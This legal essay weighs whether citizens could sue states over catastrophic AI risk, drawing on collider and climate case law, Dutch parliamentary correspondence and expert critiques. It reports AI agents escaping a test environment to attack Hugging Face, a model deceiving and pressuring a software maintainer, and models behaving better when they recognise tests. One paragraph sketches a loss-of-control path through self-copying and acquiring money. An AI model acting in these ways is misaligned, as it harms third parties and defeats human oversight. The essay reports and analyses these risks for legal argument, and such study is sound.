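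California is suing OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI confirmed the incident and published a report on 26 August. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Nicolaï (2026) relied on both reports when questioning the Dutch government in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*.

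This incident is the claimants' best evidence because part of what their theory describes happened, and outsiders have examined it. AI agents escaped the environment their developer meant to keep them in and attacked a third party without being told to. The incident does not show that people would be unable to stop such agents, since the intrusion ended.

The UK AI Security Institute studied a different incident from July in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of the institute's tests, an Anthropic model tampered with a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When researchers repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. The government would point out that the institute had switched off some safeguards and that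 newer models attacked less. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

The claimants could add warnings from inside the industry. Nicolaï cites Dutch newspaper reports from September in which Anthropic's chief executive urged AI companies to slow down while they still could, and Bengio described the situation as "code red". *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026), the Dutch government's reply to questions from the member of parliament Chris Stoffer, concerns reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Stoffer wanted stricter rules for campaign groups that sue the state, so concern about AI extends beyond supporters of public-interest litigation.

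Courts usually give weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. Some critics argue that AI companies' warnings serve the companies' interests, because they make the products sound powerful and may lead to rules that only large developers can afford to follow. This is a reason to use the warnings to support the evidence from incidents and experiments rather than replace it.

Official statements would be harder for a government to dismiss. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Ireland, Switzerland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, most of these governments also recognised that a model's ability to evade human oversight could pose severe risks.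 The governments did not concede that the harm is likely, but their statements would make it difficult for them to call it fanciful.

### The Dutch security services' "very small" chance

The Dutch state's own assessment would also help the defence. In December 2024 its two intelligence services and its counterterrorism coordinator concluded that AI that acts autonomously and gains control over people was not a threat to national security "for the time being". As Nicolaï quotes them, they called the chance that it would affect national security "very small" and expected people who deliberately misuse AI to matter more in the following years.

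Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked on 25 September 2026 whether that still held after the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. He also asked whether looking for a hostile person or state was enough when an agent with a legitimate task may choose a harmful method by itself. There was no public record of an answer by early December.

An answer could change the prospects of a Dutch suit. If the services revise their assessment upwards, AI claimants could use the new one much as Urgenda used the minister's 2009 letter on emissions. If the services stand by "very small", the claimants could ask them for their reasons, since the old assessment cannot have taken the 2026 incidents into account.

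Nicolaï's first question may be even more useful. He asked which Dutch and European authorities could detect, investigate and stop an AI system that becomes dangerous without anyone intending it, and under which laws. He noted that a draft law on the intelligence services still describes their security work as investigating people and organisations. If no authority has the power to stop such a system, the claimants could point to a specific gap, which judges find easier to examine than a general complaint about AI policy.

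On 5 October the state secretary for economic affairs and climate answered questions from two members of the lower house about AI models that break into organisations from test environments (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*). The reply to Stoffer followed on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister. The correspondence would help establish the knowledge that the *Osman* test requires, because the government can no longer claim that nobody alerted it to the danger.

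### The experts who disagree

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a stronger case for a government than the claim that AI will never be powerful. A government would probably not call witnesses who make that claim, because it has become harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and people can decide how much power to give it. They think people can control AI without solving the alignment of a superintelligent machine, through ordinary measures such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down.

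Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4, because further observation could settle whether it had any chance of hitting the Earth. They do not consider nuclear war a speculative risk. In their view, a 5% or 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction through AI is an opinion and should not determine policy. They prefer measures that would be useful whoever turns out to be right, such as stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting.

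A second criticism concerns the experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies that appear to show models plotting against their developers, and asked for clearer hypotheses and comparison conditions.

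Both works appeared before the 2026 incidents, but neither depends on such incidents being impossible. A government could describe the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary computer security failure that better containment would have prevented. The claimants would reply that the developer knew it was testing hacking abilities and still failed to contain the agents, so a state that leaves containment to developers is relying on a safeguard that has already failed. The institute's repeated tests in October also answer some of the objections to anecdotal evidence. However, they show only how certain models behaved in certain situations, and predicting a catastrophe from them requires several further inferences.

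### Would AI pass the collider test?

An AI complaint would probably get past the point where the collider complaint failed. Warnings about AI come from leading researchers, developers and governments, not from isolated critics. Independent researchers can test much of the theory behind those warnings by giving models tasks and watching what they do. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, which showed that similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years without catastrophe. CERN's review found no risk, while several leading AI developers say publicly that their technology could be extremely dangerous.

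The complaint is weakest at the last step, from agents that escape for a few days to AI that people can never bring back under control. The claimants would have to explain how this could happen without assuming an all-powerful machine, and answer Narayanan and Kapoor. One plausible account is that agents copy themselves to computers in many countries, obtain money and find new software flaws faster than people can repair them. Each part can be investigated, though nobody has observed the whole. That should be enough to show what the German court calls a comprehensible possibility, which experts are discussing and cannot completely exclude.

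AI now falls between the collider and the nuclear power stations. After July it is hard to dispute that agents can escape and cause damage, so containment is a real question, as it was for radioactivity. Whether the damage could become catastrophic is still disputed.

If a German court accepted the scenario as plausible, the "very small" chance in the Dutch assessment would not satisfy its standard, which requires that science practically rule out an apocalypse. Dutch judges do not have to apply that standard, and the Dutch services were assessing effects on national security, not the end of humanity. The German government could also point to the EU's AI Act as a suitable precaution. The claimants would then have to show that the Act is completely inadequate, and in *Neubauer* the existence of a climate law was enough to defeat a similar argument.

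### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states have a duty to act even though the science is unsettled. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and applies to any existential threat to humanity, not just to environmental damage. In their view, the principle and the right to life together give states a positive obligation to regulate the development of AI.

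Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and that most experts who warn of this do not call it likely. They rely on general agreement that the risk is not zero and on the size of the possible harm. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war.

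In that form, the argument would fail under the collider ruling. The German judges held that nobody can exclude future harm with absolute certainty, and that citizens have to live with the remaining risk. The risk from the black holes could also be described as "above zero". A survey of opinions shows that others share a warning, but it does not explain how the harm would occur.

The argument becomes much stronger if the claimants add the missing explanation. The German court imposes its own duty of precaution once there is a comprehensible path to catastrophe, and the events of 2026 help supply one. Druzin and colleagues wrote before those events, so they had to rely more on expert opinion. Their account of the law is also partly out of date. They found that the AI Act did not directly address the risk of human extinction, but the EU's code of practice has since listed loss of control among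 the risks developers should assess.

Their premise about international law is also open to challenge. States and courts disagree about whether precaution is a binding general principle or only an approach that particular treaties adopt. The European Court of Human Rights referred to the precautionary principle when it applied Article 8 in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), but that was an environmental case about a cyanide spill from a gold mine, and the court has been careful not to extend its climate rules to other dangers.

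Even if the article is right, a duty in international law does not give anyone a court to enforce it in. In the Netherlands, only written treaty provisions can prevail over a statute, so an unwritten principle would have to enter through the interpretation of Articles 2 and 8 ECHR, as the precautionary principle did in *Urgenda*. In Britain the residents would still have to qualify as victims, and in Italy claimants would still need a judge with jurisdiction. The article is most useful to claimants who already have a route to court, as an argument about the content of the right to life.

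### The missing yardstick

A court that accepts both the danger and the duty must still decide how much protection is enough. The climate range worked as a standard because it concerned something a state could measure and control, scientists had connected it to the harm, and the defendant had accepted it for years. No available standard for AI has all of these qualities.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and both the EU and South Korea use it to decide which models need extra rules. But the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations only identify models that deserve attention. Nobody has shown that a model above either threshold is unsafe or that one below it is safe, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. A cap on computing would therefore lack the kind of scientific basis that links a carbon budget to a temperature.

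A limit on the probability of disaster would be closer to what a judge needs. Nuclear safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency have proposed that a new plant should suffer severe core damage no more than about once in 100,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. For loss of control over AI, the only figures are experts' estimates, which range from almost zero to more than 50%. If a court ordered the state to keep the risk below one in a million, nobody could tell whether the state had complied.

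The third candidate is a limit on dangerous abilities. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds. Such a limit could become the nearest equivalent to the climate range, since testers can check whether a model can copy itself or evade monitoring. So far, each company largely sets its own limit, and governments have not agreed on a common one that a court could enforce. Test results are also less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

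Until they do, claimants would be wiser to ask for a procedure than a level of safety. The collider ruling includes a modest version of this, a duty to gather knowledge and have experts analyse the risk. A judge can check whether a government has assessed loss of control since July 2026, whether it considered the main opposing views, and whether any authority has the power and the plans to respond to an escaped system. The Dutch government would fail the first check unless it has updated its assessment of December 2024. An order to produce a new assessment would not by itself protect anybody, but it would require the government to put its reasons in writing, and claimants could use them in the next case.
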